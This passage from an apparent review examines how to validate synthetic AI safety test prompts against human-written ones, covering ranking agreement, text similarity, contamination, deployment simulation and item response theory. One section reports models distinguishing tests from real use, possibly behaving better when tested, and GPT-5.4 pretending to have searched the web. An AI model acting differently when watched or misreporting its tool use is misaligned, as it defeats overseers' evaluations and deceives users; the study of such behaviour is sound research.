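The researchers checked whether people and the model gave messages the same emotion and intensity labels, but did not compare the two sets' words or topics. They put the messages that passed into a "Gold Dataset". That name can mislead, because the dataset is a filtered collection that includes machine-written messages, not a human-written standard.

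### Valid questions that are easier to answer

Reading comprehension tests have clearer right answers than safety tests, so there is less doubt about scoring. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written benchmarks. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. The study separates two qualities that a safety developer might confuse, although it was not about safety itself: whether a test item follows the instructions and whether it is as hard as the original.

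Sixteen language-processing researchers compared human-written and generated questions and edits without being told which were which. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The generated items tended to be simpler and to follow the guidelines more literally, which probably raised their validity ratings.

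Gill and colleagues then gave five models valid generated questions and the corresponding human-written ones. The CondaQA figures show accuracy, and the DROP figures show how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
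| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last to first, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings was −0.2. A stricter score required a model to answer a question correctly for a passage and all three of its edited versions. On this score, Llama ranked first on the human-written items (51.2%) and last on the generated ones (36.4%).

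On DROP, however, the five models kept the same order even though their scores rose by 17 to 24 points. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their DROP results suggest that this conclusion is too broad, or at least that it depends on the benchmark.

Some of the difference in difficulty may come from how people selected the questions. The original DROP questions, unlike the generated ones, had to be questions that an older question-answering model got wrong. The researchers also dropped generated questions if fewer than two of three annotators agreed on the answer. This is a good way to remove ambiguous questions, but it may also have removed hard ones. A safety developer who filters synthetic prompts for clarity could end up with an easier test for the same reason.

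### Synthetic tests that preserve rankings

In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx found that whether human-written and synthetic questions rank systems similarly depends on what kind of systems are compared. They tested systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from the results. For each of four collections, they compared rankings on about 100 human-written questions with rankings on 100 questions written by GPT-4o.

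The researchers first kept the language model fixed and changed how many passages the system could retrieve. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average τ of 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, a word-overlap measure, and 0.67 with a measure of meaning. The average was only 0.08 for a score of how well the system ordered its search results. When the researchers kept the search fixed and compared five language models, many of the correlations were low and some were negative.

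Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons for the second result, but they didn't test them separately. Most of the synthetic questions were more specific and technical than the vague questions real users ask, which made the task different, and the synthetic questions' style may have favoured some language models. Each ranking also included only four or five systems, and two random orders of four systems have a τ of at least 0.67 about 17% of the time.

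If the same pattern holds for safety, a synthetic set might be good enough to compare two versions of one model, such as before and after a change to its instructions, but less reliable for comparing models from different companies. A change that makes one model safer could help on both the synthetic and the human-written prompts, while different models may react differently to the generator's style.

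The best evidence for synthetic tests comes from factual questions. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had models write new questions about passages from 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. They then compared 13 models' scores on the two sets of questions using Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which measures how well the rankings agree. Both have a maximum of 1.

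| Who wrote the synthetic questions | Scores, multiple choice (Pearson) | Ranking, multiple choice (Spearman) | Ranking, open-ended (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.91 is high, but the results depended heavily on the generator and the type of question. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy multiple-choice questions that every model scored close to 100%, yet the small differences in their scores ranked the models fairly well. Majurski and Matuszek noticed that longer synthetic questions tended to be easier, possibly because the extra detail helped models find the answer.

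Llama 4 Maverick had rewritten most of the study's human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and a model had supplied wrong options where the original had none. Maverick's own questions gave the best match in the multiple-choice ranking, possibly because they shared a style with the questions it had rewritten. The researchers got almost the same results when they used two other models for the rewriting, so a shared style probably isn't the main reason for the agreement.

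A bigger problem for safety developers is that the 13 models ranged from 3 billion to over 200 billion parameters, so nearly any reasonable test of knowledge should rank the smallest below the largest. Safety developers often compare models that are much closer together. If two models have true failure rates of 7% and 9%, and their results are independent, the worse model has about a 12% chance of appearing safer on a fresh set of 500 prompts from the same source. A developer should therefore check how well rankings agree between two halves of the human-written set before blaming a disagreement on the synthetic prompts.

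### The same total with different categories

A synthetic test can reproduce the original test's overall ranking of models but not its results on individual subjects. *YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that generates tests from documents, and uses it to recreate seven subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. It tests eight models. Their average scores over all seven subjects had a Spearman correlation of 1.0 with their averages on the original. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.30.

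The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the models ranked differently within each subject. It can also happen if the generated questions are unusually hard in one subject and easy in another. The following invented failure rates show how this could affect a safety test:

| Category | Model 1, human-written | Model 1, synthetic | Model 2, human-written | Model 2, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
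| Self-harm | 20% | 5% | 24% | 7% |
| Fraud | 4% | 19% | 6% | 23% |
| Average | 12% | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both sets give the same average failure rate for each model, and Model 1 is safer in both categories with either set. But the human-written prompts show a serious problem with self-harm, while the synthetic prompts show one with fraud, so a developer who used the synthetic set to decide what to fix would work on the wrong problem. The Spearman correlation between the two sets' failure rates, across the four combinations of model and category, is −0.6.

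The kind of agreement a developer needs depends on how they will use the results. Someone choosing between two models may need only the ranking to match. A company that releases a model only if it fails on fewer than 5% of prompts needs the failure rate to match, and a team looking for weaknesses needs it to match in each category. The self-harm prompts in Rashid and colleagues' study would be adequate for choosing between models but not for applying the 5% rule.

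### Does text similarity predict usefulness?

The studies so far compare results without comparing word weights. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) measured TF-IDF similarity, but for training data, not tests. They generated examples in 11 languages, including Welsh and Telugu, for three tasks: recognising what a user wants, classifying topics, and detecting positive or negative sentiment. They trained a smaller model on the synthetic examples and scored it on real ones.

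The researchers compared seven ways of generating the examples. The methods differed in whether the generator saw label descriptions, whether it saw sample texts in English or in the target language, and whether a model filtered the output. The researchers also used TF-IDF and embeddings to measure how similar each method's synthetic examples were to human data.

On the task of recognising what users want, the synthetic sets produced by different methods were about equally similar to the human data, but the average F1 score of the model trained on them ranged from 82.5 to 87.7 out of 100. Training on the same amount of human data gave 92.8.

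Filtering gives a similar result. When the generator used sample texts in the target language, filtering its output raised the F1 score by 1.9 points for topic classification and 2.9 points for sentiment. Yet filtering clearly increased similarity to human data for topics and changed it very little for sentiment. (When the generator also had label descriptions, filtering didn't help with sentiment at all.)

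Anikina and colleagues don't report a correlation between similarity and F1. Similarity and usefulness did increase together in some cases, as when target-language samples generally improved both. The results therefore show that TF-IDF similarity is an unreliable guide to training value, but not that the two are unrelated.

A prompt set can also be useful for training without being a valid test. Blunt requests for self-harm instructions could help teach a model to refuse, but a test full of them would do little to measure whether the model notices indirect signs of distress. Examples unlike the human data may even help training by adding variety, but they could change the failure rate in a test.

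The closest safety evidence is probably the DiveR-CT comparison, in which the queries most similar in wording to the curated set were the weakest attacks. But the comparison didn't use TF-IDF, and it can't show whether two prompt sets would rank models the same way.

Two prompt sets may give similar results even when their topics differ. Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from textbooks in six subjects and compared them with an existing exam benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The specific topics of the questions didn't match, and a manual check found mistakes in 9 of 120 generated questions and answers. The Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on the two sets was still 0.83. Rejecting the synthetic test because its topics differed would have meant losing a fairly good way to rank those models.

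## Is the human-written set a sound standard?

All the checks so far use the human-written set as the standard, so any difference from it counts against the synthetic set. But the people who write safety prompts are often researchers guessing what users will ask, and their guesses can be wrong.

Röttger and colleagues found that 70 of the 144 safety datasets in their review (48.6%) were human-written, usually by the researchers who published them. Another 26 (18.1%) came from human-written templates with slots for different words. Very few contained naturalistic prompts, meaning messages that people sent while using a model. Datasets with 1,000 entries or fewer tended to be the researchers' own work. One had 40 prompts, all testing whether a model would produce hate speech.

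That review stops in December 2024. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% test only for risks their designers had already defined, 89% use a fixed dataset, and 68% use isolated, single-turn exchanges. They call these counts indicative because they coded the benchmarks by hand. Their main figures describe what the benchmarks test, not who wrote the prompts. They also recommend checking synthetic data against how people actually use a system, which is a different standard from a hand-written set.

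Some benchmark developers have similar doubts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five of them and found that it was unclear how to make results carry over to real use. The developers also said it is hard to get raters to agree on what counts as safe. Five interviews can't show how common these concerns are, but if experts disagree about what is harmful, a reference set from one team partly reflects that team's opinions.

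### What a small expert set leaves out

Earlier studies of how well models answer security and privacy questions used common misconceptions and frequently asked questions chosen by experts. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead searched for real questions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and found 14,727 prompts about security or privacy.

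The researchers read 450 of these prompts, 50 from each of nine categories. A third asked for general knowledge, many of them through exam-style questions. Another 10.2% asked about the model's own security abilities and limits, and 6.9% asked for help with attacks or other harmful acts. A list of common misconceptions would probably contain little of this. The percentages don't show how common each kind of request is overall, because the researchers took equal numbers from each category. They also excluded conversations that WildChat had flagged as toxic, so the share of harmful requests is probably too low.

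A gap in the reference set can make a better synthetic set score worse. Suppose 10% of real security prompts ask about the model itself, but the experts wrote none of these. A synthetic set that matched real use exactly would have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.05 bits from the experts' set, even if all the other topics were in proportion. A synthetic set that matched the experts' set, gap included, would score a perfect 0. A small random sample of real messages could also have gaps. If a kind of request makes up 2% of real use, a random sample of 50 messages has a 36% chance of containing none.

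The proportions can be wrong even if nothing is missing. Yu and colleagues combine estimates of how often four kinds of request appear in WildChat with the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused such requests on an existing benchmark:

| Request | Share of WildChat queries | Share not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 15.2% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 19.4% |
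| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 4.9% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% |

On a reference set split evenly between the four, the model would fail to refuse 10.4% of prompts. If the set had WildChat's proportions, the figure would be 15.4%, because 86% of the prompts would involve sexual content. There are good reasons to include extra prompts about rare harms, as discussed earlier, but a synthetic set that matches an evenly split reference set will reproduce the 10.4%, and the comparison will not show that real use has a different mix.

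WildChat isn't a perfect standard either. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised conversations, and someone in crisis might well have declined that offer.

### When the agreement is built in

A synthetic set can also match the reference set because both have the same origins. This happens most directly through seeding, where the developer gives the generator some reference prompts as examples. Röttger and colleagues mention a dataset for which the language model Llama-70b-chat expanded a small expert-written set of cyberattack instructions into 1,000 prompts. A high similarity score between those prompts and the experts' originals would mostly show that the model had followed its examples.

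Using the same list of harm categories for both sets has a similar effect on topics. Suppose a developer writes ten prompts for each of five categories and then asks a model for 100 prompts in each. By choosing equal numbers, the developer has already set each category's share at 20% in both sets, so a topic model that recovers the categories will give a divergence of 0.

A reference set and the examples given to a generator could come from the same older collection without the developer knowing. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets released in 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 released in 2023. A generator may also have been trained on a public reference set, in which case it could reproduce the wording without being given any examples.

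Agreement of this kind is weak evidence because a bad synthetic set would probably show it too. Suppose a developer gives a synthetic set a 50% chance of being sound and expects a sound set to pass the similarity check 95% of the time. If the generator had seen the reference prompts, an unsound set might pass 90% of the time, and passing would raise the chance that the set is sound to only 51%. If the generator had not seen them and an unsound set passed only 30% of the time, passing would raise that chance to 76%.

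Seeding can still be a reasonable way to write prompts. Examples can keep a generator on topic, and two tests of the same harms need a common definition of those harms. A low score is also informative, because a seeded generator that can't match its own examples probably has a fault.

### A reference set that nobody has used

The remedy is to compare the synthetic set with human-written prompts that neither the generator nor its designers have seen. The designers matter because they can copy a reference set indirectly, by rewriting the instructions until the output looks right. A sound procedure would be:

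1. Use one set of human-written prompts to choose the categories, write the instructions and supply examples.
2. Have different people write or collect a second set, and keep it from the designers.
3. Fix the generator's instructions, the filters, the similarity measure and the margin.
4. Generate the synthetic set and compare it with the second set once.
5. If the result leads to changes in the generator, collect a new set before testing again.

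The people in step 2 should know what the test is for but shouldn't see the developer's list of categories, or the topics will match for the same reason as before. Their prompts should also be unpublished, so that the generator can't have trained on them. Real messages are even better, if their writers have agreed to this use.

Holding back half of an existing reference set takes less work but solves only part of the problem. The generator can't copy prompts it wasn't given, but the same people wrote both halves, so both reflect the same habits and gaps. If the prompts are divided at random, the developer can also estimate copying by comparing the synthetic set with each half. For example, if its cosine similarity is 0.86 with the half the generator was given and 0.74 with the half held back, the difference is a rough measure of copying. As with the split-half baseline, the developer should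 average over several random splits, but here each split needs a new synthetic set.

### When closeness is a fault

Some benchmark developers try to make their prompts unlike existing ones because a target model may have been trained on public test prompts, a problem known as contamination. Such a model can score well by recognising the prompts, even if it would respond unsafely to a new request of the same kind.

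SSP-Bench, the system by Deniz and colleagues, chooses its final prompts partly for their novelty. It embeds each candidate and measures the distance to the nearest prompt in the existing tests. A greater distance improves the candidate's score, as do its difficulty, its ability to separate strong models from weak ones, and its difference from the prompts already chosen. The system also removes near-duplicates, meaning prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The documentation of aiXamine, the evaluation platform that runs the benchmark, describes a stricter rule, under which the system drops candidates that are too similar to public sets such as BeaverTails and WildGuard.

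GPT-4o had a safety score of 97.3% on the existing leaderboard and 68.0% on SSP-Bench, which suggests why a developer might want new prompts. Contamination may explain the gap, but it could also arise because SSP-Bench deliberately selects difficult prompts and the leaderboard also averages in tests of a different kind.

A novelty filter doesn't make a synthetic set independent of older ones. Deniz and colleagues list existing collections of red-teaming prompts and a database of real AI incidents among the sources for their safety generator. The filter removes prompts that look too much like older ones, but the ideas in the remaining prompts may still come from the same sources.

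SSP-Bench also shows that prompt sets can produce similar model rankings without similar wording. The researchers ran the whole process three times. On average, a safety prompt from one run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.59 with its nearest neighbour in another run, but the model rankings had an average Kendall's τ of about 0.93. All three runs used the same method, so this doesn't show that the rankings would match those from real users' messages. To check the prompts, the researchers had two people independently label 200 of them as safe, unsafe or borderline, and the two agreed on 93.5% of them.

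How closely a synthetic set should resemble the human-written reference set depends on its purpose. A developer who wants a larger version of a private, representative reference set should want a close resemblance. If the reference set is public and the target model may have trained on it, close copies are a drawback. Even with a private set, an exact copy of a reference prompt adds no new information about the target model.

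The two aims conflict less if the developer applies them at different levels. The synthetic set as a whole should have the same subjects, intents and severity as the reference set, while individual prompts should be no closer to the reference prompts than one person's prompts are to another's. But if most people ask about hiding self-harm in one of a few common ways, and public datasets already include those ways, a strict novelty filter will remove the most typical questions and leave the unusual ones.

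### Testing on real conversations

A developer with access to real conversations can avoid writing prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its own models. The researchers randomly sample users' messages to an existing model, with the conversation before each one, and have an unreleased model write the next response. A grader model then counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. After the new model's release, the researchers repeat the count on its real conversations to check the prediction.

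The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. The researchers removed identifying information and included only conversations from people who allowed their use. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the sample doesn't represent all use.

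The best-known result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for existing tests. These figures cover only the 13 cases of disallowed content where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got 12 right and the existing tests got 7. Three of the existing tests' six errors were ties on extremist content, where both versions of the model had a measured failure rate of 0%. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would have 9 out of 10 right and the existing tests 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap.

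News coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* calls the existing tests "standard tests". They consisted of real users' messages that OpenAI had selected because they had provoked misbehaviour before, not hand-written or synthetic questions. That selection alone changed the results. On these difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 16.9% of those about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, it produced 13.7 violations involving violence and 110.2 involving sexual content per 100,000 responses. The order reversed because the real figures also depend on how often users ask for each kind of content.

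The simulation also made some large errors. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the actual figure was 35.2. Overall, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful for the problems whose rates changed a lot.

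Williams and colleagues also tested how easily a model could tell a test from real use. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its responses to tests and to users, and asked it which were which. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user.

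The figure for traditional tests probably overstates the problem for a typical safety prompt set. Those tests included coding tasks and competition maths, and GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A one-line question about self-harm has fewer such signs. Recognising a test when asked also differs from noticing one unprompted. In two groups of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

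These results give developers reason to doubt that either hand-written or synthetic prompts match real use, but the study didn't test which is closer. Developers without private data can get some of the same benefit from public conversations. Predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations, even though the WildChat messages dated from 2023 and 2024.

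Real conversations are least useful for rare harms. If a severe failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Developers therefore still need people or models to write prompts about such cases.

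## What evidence would show that both sets test the same thing?

Developers will keep needing synthetic prompts, at least for rare harms, and they need more than a similarity score to justify using them. Specialists in educational and psychological testing justify a test by stating what its scores are for, listing the assumptions that use depends on, and testing the one most likely to be false. Agreement in words and topics supports only part of one such assumption.

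### Validation as an argument

The idea that validity belongs to a use of test results, not to the test itself, owes much to the psychologist Samuel Messick's work in the 1980s. Michael Kane later turned it into a procedure in which researchers write out every inference between the answers and the final conclusion, then look for evidence on the doubtful ones. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, take a similar approach. They list a test's content as one of five sources of evidence, along with how test-takers arrive at their answers, the internal structure of the scores, their relations with other measures, and the consequences of testing.

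*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a safety benchmark. The data are the prompts each model passed or failed, and the claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is that a single tendency to refuse drives all the responses. If several tendencies drive them, the score combines those tendencies, and a higher score doesn't support the claim.

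Many developers never state a claim precisely enough to test. Bean, Hafner and colleagues reviewed more than 400 benchmarks and report in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) first separates claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. "This chatbot gives a crisis number in 95% of conversations about suicide" is about a criterion that a developer can count, while "This chatbot is safe for teenagers" is about a construct and needs more evidence.

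Suppose a developer claims, from 1,000 synthetic prompts, that Model A handles teenagers' messages about self-harm more safely than Model B. The claim depends on at least five assumptions:

1. The prompts cover the subjects that teenagers raise.
2. The prompts have the intents, speakers and severity that the developer meant them to have.
3. The rater marks responses accurately for both models.
4. The models respond to the synthetic prompts for the same reasons that they respond to human-written ones.
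5. The ranking would hold for real messages.

TF-IDF similarity and topic agreement are only partial evidence for the first assumption, because they show at most that the synthetic set covers what the reference set covers.

If the developer gives the fourth assumption a 50% chance of being true and each of the others 90%, the chance that all five are true is 33%, assuming they are independent. Better topic evidence that raised the first from 90% to 99% would increase this to only 36%, while evidence that raised the fourth from 50% to 80% would increase it to 52%.

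### What a failure rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when two rates of this kind are comparable. They write about attack success rates, the share of attempts that provoke a model into bad behaviour, but their reasoning also applies to failure rates. A measured rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand. For a failure rate, the estimand is

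α = E[s(R; P)], with prompt P drawn from a distribution 𝒟

Here R is the model's response, and s is 1 if the response is truly unsafe and 0 otherwise. 𝒟 is the distribution of prompts the developer cares about. The estimand also depends on test conditions, such as the model's instructions and the number of attempts. In practice, the developer replaces 𝒟 with a finite prompt set and s with a judge that makes mistakes.

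Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two estimands makes sense. In their example, a medical study compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be unfair at any sample size. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. A confidence interval covers the chance variation from using a limited number of prompts, but it doesn't account for a judge that is consistently wrong.

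Word and topic checks compare two samples of prompts, so they provide evidence about 𝒟 but not about s or the conditions. A developer could run the same prompts twice, once with instructions to offer crisis resources and once without, and get very different failure rates even though the two sets have a cosine similarity of 1.

### Why refusal is a poor measure of safety

The definition of an unsafe response can also make two sets agree for the wrong reason. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's advice on construct validity, including its argument that a model could score well on a refusal test by declining every question about suicide, yet fail to support the user or direct them to human help.

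Matching failure rates are informative only if the target model passes some prompts and fails others. A model that refused every prompt and never offered crisis resources would have a failure rate of 0% on both the human-written and the synthetic set if the test counted only compliance as a failure, and 100% on both if the test required crisis resources. The rates would match in either case, even if the synthetic prompts were poor imitations of the human-written ones.

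Anthropic recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, separate guidance for grant applicants, Anthropic also asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail. A developer can follow both recommendations by including harmless requests in each set and reporting the two kinds of failure separately.

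### Blind expert ratings

Experts can check the second assumption, about intent, speaker and severity, by reading the prompts without knowing who wrote them:

1. Write definitions of each harm category, intent and level of severity, with examples.
2. Draw perhaps 200 prompts at random from each set, remove format labels, and shuffle them together.
3. Add about 20 decoys, such as a malicious request with a benign label.
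4. Have at least three people with relevant knowledge, such as clinicians for self-harm, rate every prompt independently.
5. Report the ratings and the agreement between raters separately for each set.

With 200 prompts per set, if the experts approve 90% of each, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in approval rates is about ±5 percentage points, which is barely narrow enough to show equivalence with a five-point margin.

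Percentage agreement can mislead when raters approve almost everything, so researchers usually correct it for chance:

corrected agreement = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of prompts on which two raters agree, and e is the agreement expected by chance. The popular statistics define e differently. If each rater says yes to a share y of the prompts, Cohen's kappa uses y² + (1 − y)², and Gwet's AC1 uses 2y(1 − y).

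Suppose two experts both approve 94 of 100 prompts, and each rejects three that the other approves. They agree on 94%, and y is 97%. Kappa is −0.03, which suggests no agreement beyond chance, but AC1 is 0.94. Both figures are correct, because the experts agree that most prompts are fine but never agree on which ones are faulty.

In the human validation of *OpenSafeIntent*, four annotators rated the prompts as human-like 92.8% of the time, with an agreement score (AC1) of 0.85. Under the standard AC1 formula, that score means two annotators agreed on about 87% of items. Two people who each said yes to a random 92.8% of items would agree on 86.6%. The ratings are therefore good evidence that most of the prompts sound natural, but not that the annotators could pick out the ones that don't. Including decoys with known faults would show whether they could.

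The annotators also rated only machine-written prompts, after a model had screened them for intent and natural phrasing. Without ratings of human-written prompts for comparison, it's hard to say whether 92.8% is high. Experts can rate human writing harshly too, as they did in the study by Gill and colleagues.

### Reproducing a known effect

Prompts can seem natural and still fail to test what they are meant to test. In *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*, Alzahrani (2025) examined this problem with AI-generated materials for experiments on how people process language. Participants rated the materials, and separate experiments tested whether they produced an effect that earlier researchers had found with human-made ones.

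One of the effects is that people who hear "the boy will eat" tend to look at a picture of a cake before the speaker names it. For this experiment, an AI tool voiced 16 sentences adapted from an earlier study. The other two experiments tested grammatical prediction in Arabic and the effect of sentence structure on reading in English.

In both English experiments, participants rated the AI materials as highly as the human ones or higher, but the expected effect did not appear. In the Arabic experiment, participants rated the AI materials lower, and the effect did appear. Quality ratings therefore did not predict which materials would produce the effect. But three experiments are too few to show that ratings are generally useless, and the missing effects may have other causes. For example, the cake experiment had only 26 participants and tracked their eyes through ordinary webcams.

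A safety developer can run a similar test by finding an edit that changes a target model's failure rate on the reference set and then making the same edit to the synthetic set. The edit could be a statement that the user is 14, or a loaded word like those in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*. For example:

| Prompt set | Original prompts | With a loaded word | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 12% | 6% | −6 points |
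| Synthetic | 12% | 11% | −1 point |

The two sets have the same failure rate before the edit, but adding the word changes their rates by different amounts. The synthetic prompts may already contain obvious warning signs, so that one more makes little difference. With 500 prompts per set, the five-point gap between the two changes in failure rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the results are independent. Using the same prompts before and after the edit usually makes the estimate more precise.

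Intent is probably the most important feature to vary. *OpenSafeIntent* counts a group of matched prompts as safe only if the model responds safely to all three versions: benign, dual-use and malicious. Suppose one model responds safely to two prompts in every group, while another responds safely to all three in two-thirds of the groups and to none in the rest. Both respond safely to 67% of prompts, but the first model has no safe groups, while 67% of the second model's groups are safe. A developer could write matched versions of prompts from both sets and compare the percentage of safe groups as well as the percentage of safe responses.

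A known-effect test covers only the features the developer thinks to vary, and an edit can change more than the intended feature. For example, adding "I'm 14" to a question about malpractice insurance lowers the user's apparent age but also makes the question odd.

### Agreement with other results

Another check is whether several target models get similar results on both sets. Bean and colleagues call agreement between tests of similar things convergent validity. The developer runs every model on both sets under identical conditions and compares the rankings, the overall failure rates, and the failure rates in each category. The earlier studies of model results show that one of these can match while the others don't, so all three matter.

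Chance errors in both sets lower the correlation between their scores. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sets' reliabilities. A set's reliability is the correlation its scores would have with those from another set of the same size and kind. If the observed correlation is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.72/√(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85, so the sets seem to measure closely related but not identical things. With only four or five models, the correction is too unstable to trust and can give a value above 1.

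Researchers could check how well results on each set predict an outside outcome, such as the rate at which clinicians find unsafe responses in real conversations. If the synthetic set's results predicted that rate more accurately, its differences from the human-written set would be improvements.

OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models with better scores on one of its tests tended to behave better in real use. However, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Such a test could be useful for ranking models even if its failure rates are wrong. OpenAI gives no figures for either finding, so readers can't tell how strong the relationship was.

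Developers usually get outcome data after a model's release, and few have it for more than a handful of models. OpenAI notes that changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare, and that safeguards limit what developers can learn about how a model would behave without them.

### Item response theory

A developer with results from many target models can ask whether the two sets differ only in difficulty or measure different things. Item response theory (IRT) separates these possibilities by estimating the properties of each prompt along with the ability of each model. The common two-parameter formula is

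P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to respond safely. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The prompt's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability near b.

| Model's ability θ | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0 | a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 38% | 2% |
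| 0 | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 50% |

The first prompt separates safer models from less safe ones much better than the second does. The third is a harder version of the first. If all synthetic prompts were harder in this way, every model would fail more often on them, but the models' expected ranking would stay the same.

Probably the most direct statistical test of whether both sets test the same thing is to compare two item response theory (IRT) models, one with a single ability and one with separate abilities for human-written and synthetic prompts. The developer can fit both models to some of the responses and compare how well they predict the rest. If separate abilities improve the predictions, or the two abilities correlate well below 1, the sets differ in more than difficulty.

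Stewart and colleagues did this with different kinds of request instead of human-written and synthetic prompts. They used the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out responses with an error (log-loss) of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-ability model. Copyright requests were the most distinct, presumably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. Without them, using separate abilities for the other two kinds reduced the error only slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278.

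The largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for patterns in these estimates. Among the 134 models with complete scores, three factors explained 77% of the variance in ability. The researchers called these factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

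Five of the eight benchmarks were meant to test refusal of harmful requests, but only three of them grouped together. Of the other two, Do-Not-Answer grouped with a test of truthfulness, and AdvBench grouped with a test of health-related requests. A shared purpose doesn't guarantee that two tests measure the same thing. Scoring may have contributed to the AdvBench pairing, because AdvBench and the health test were the only two benchmarks that scored responses by matching strings of text. A developer should use the same judge for both prompt sets, so that a difference in scoring isn't mistaken for a difference between the prompts.

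In their main analyses, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues group prompts by benchmark, not by who wrote them, so the results don't show whether human-written and synthetic prompts measure the same abilities. But the researchers are releasing their data, so someone could label each prompt by origin and check.

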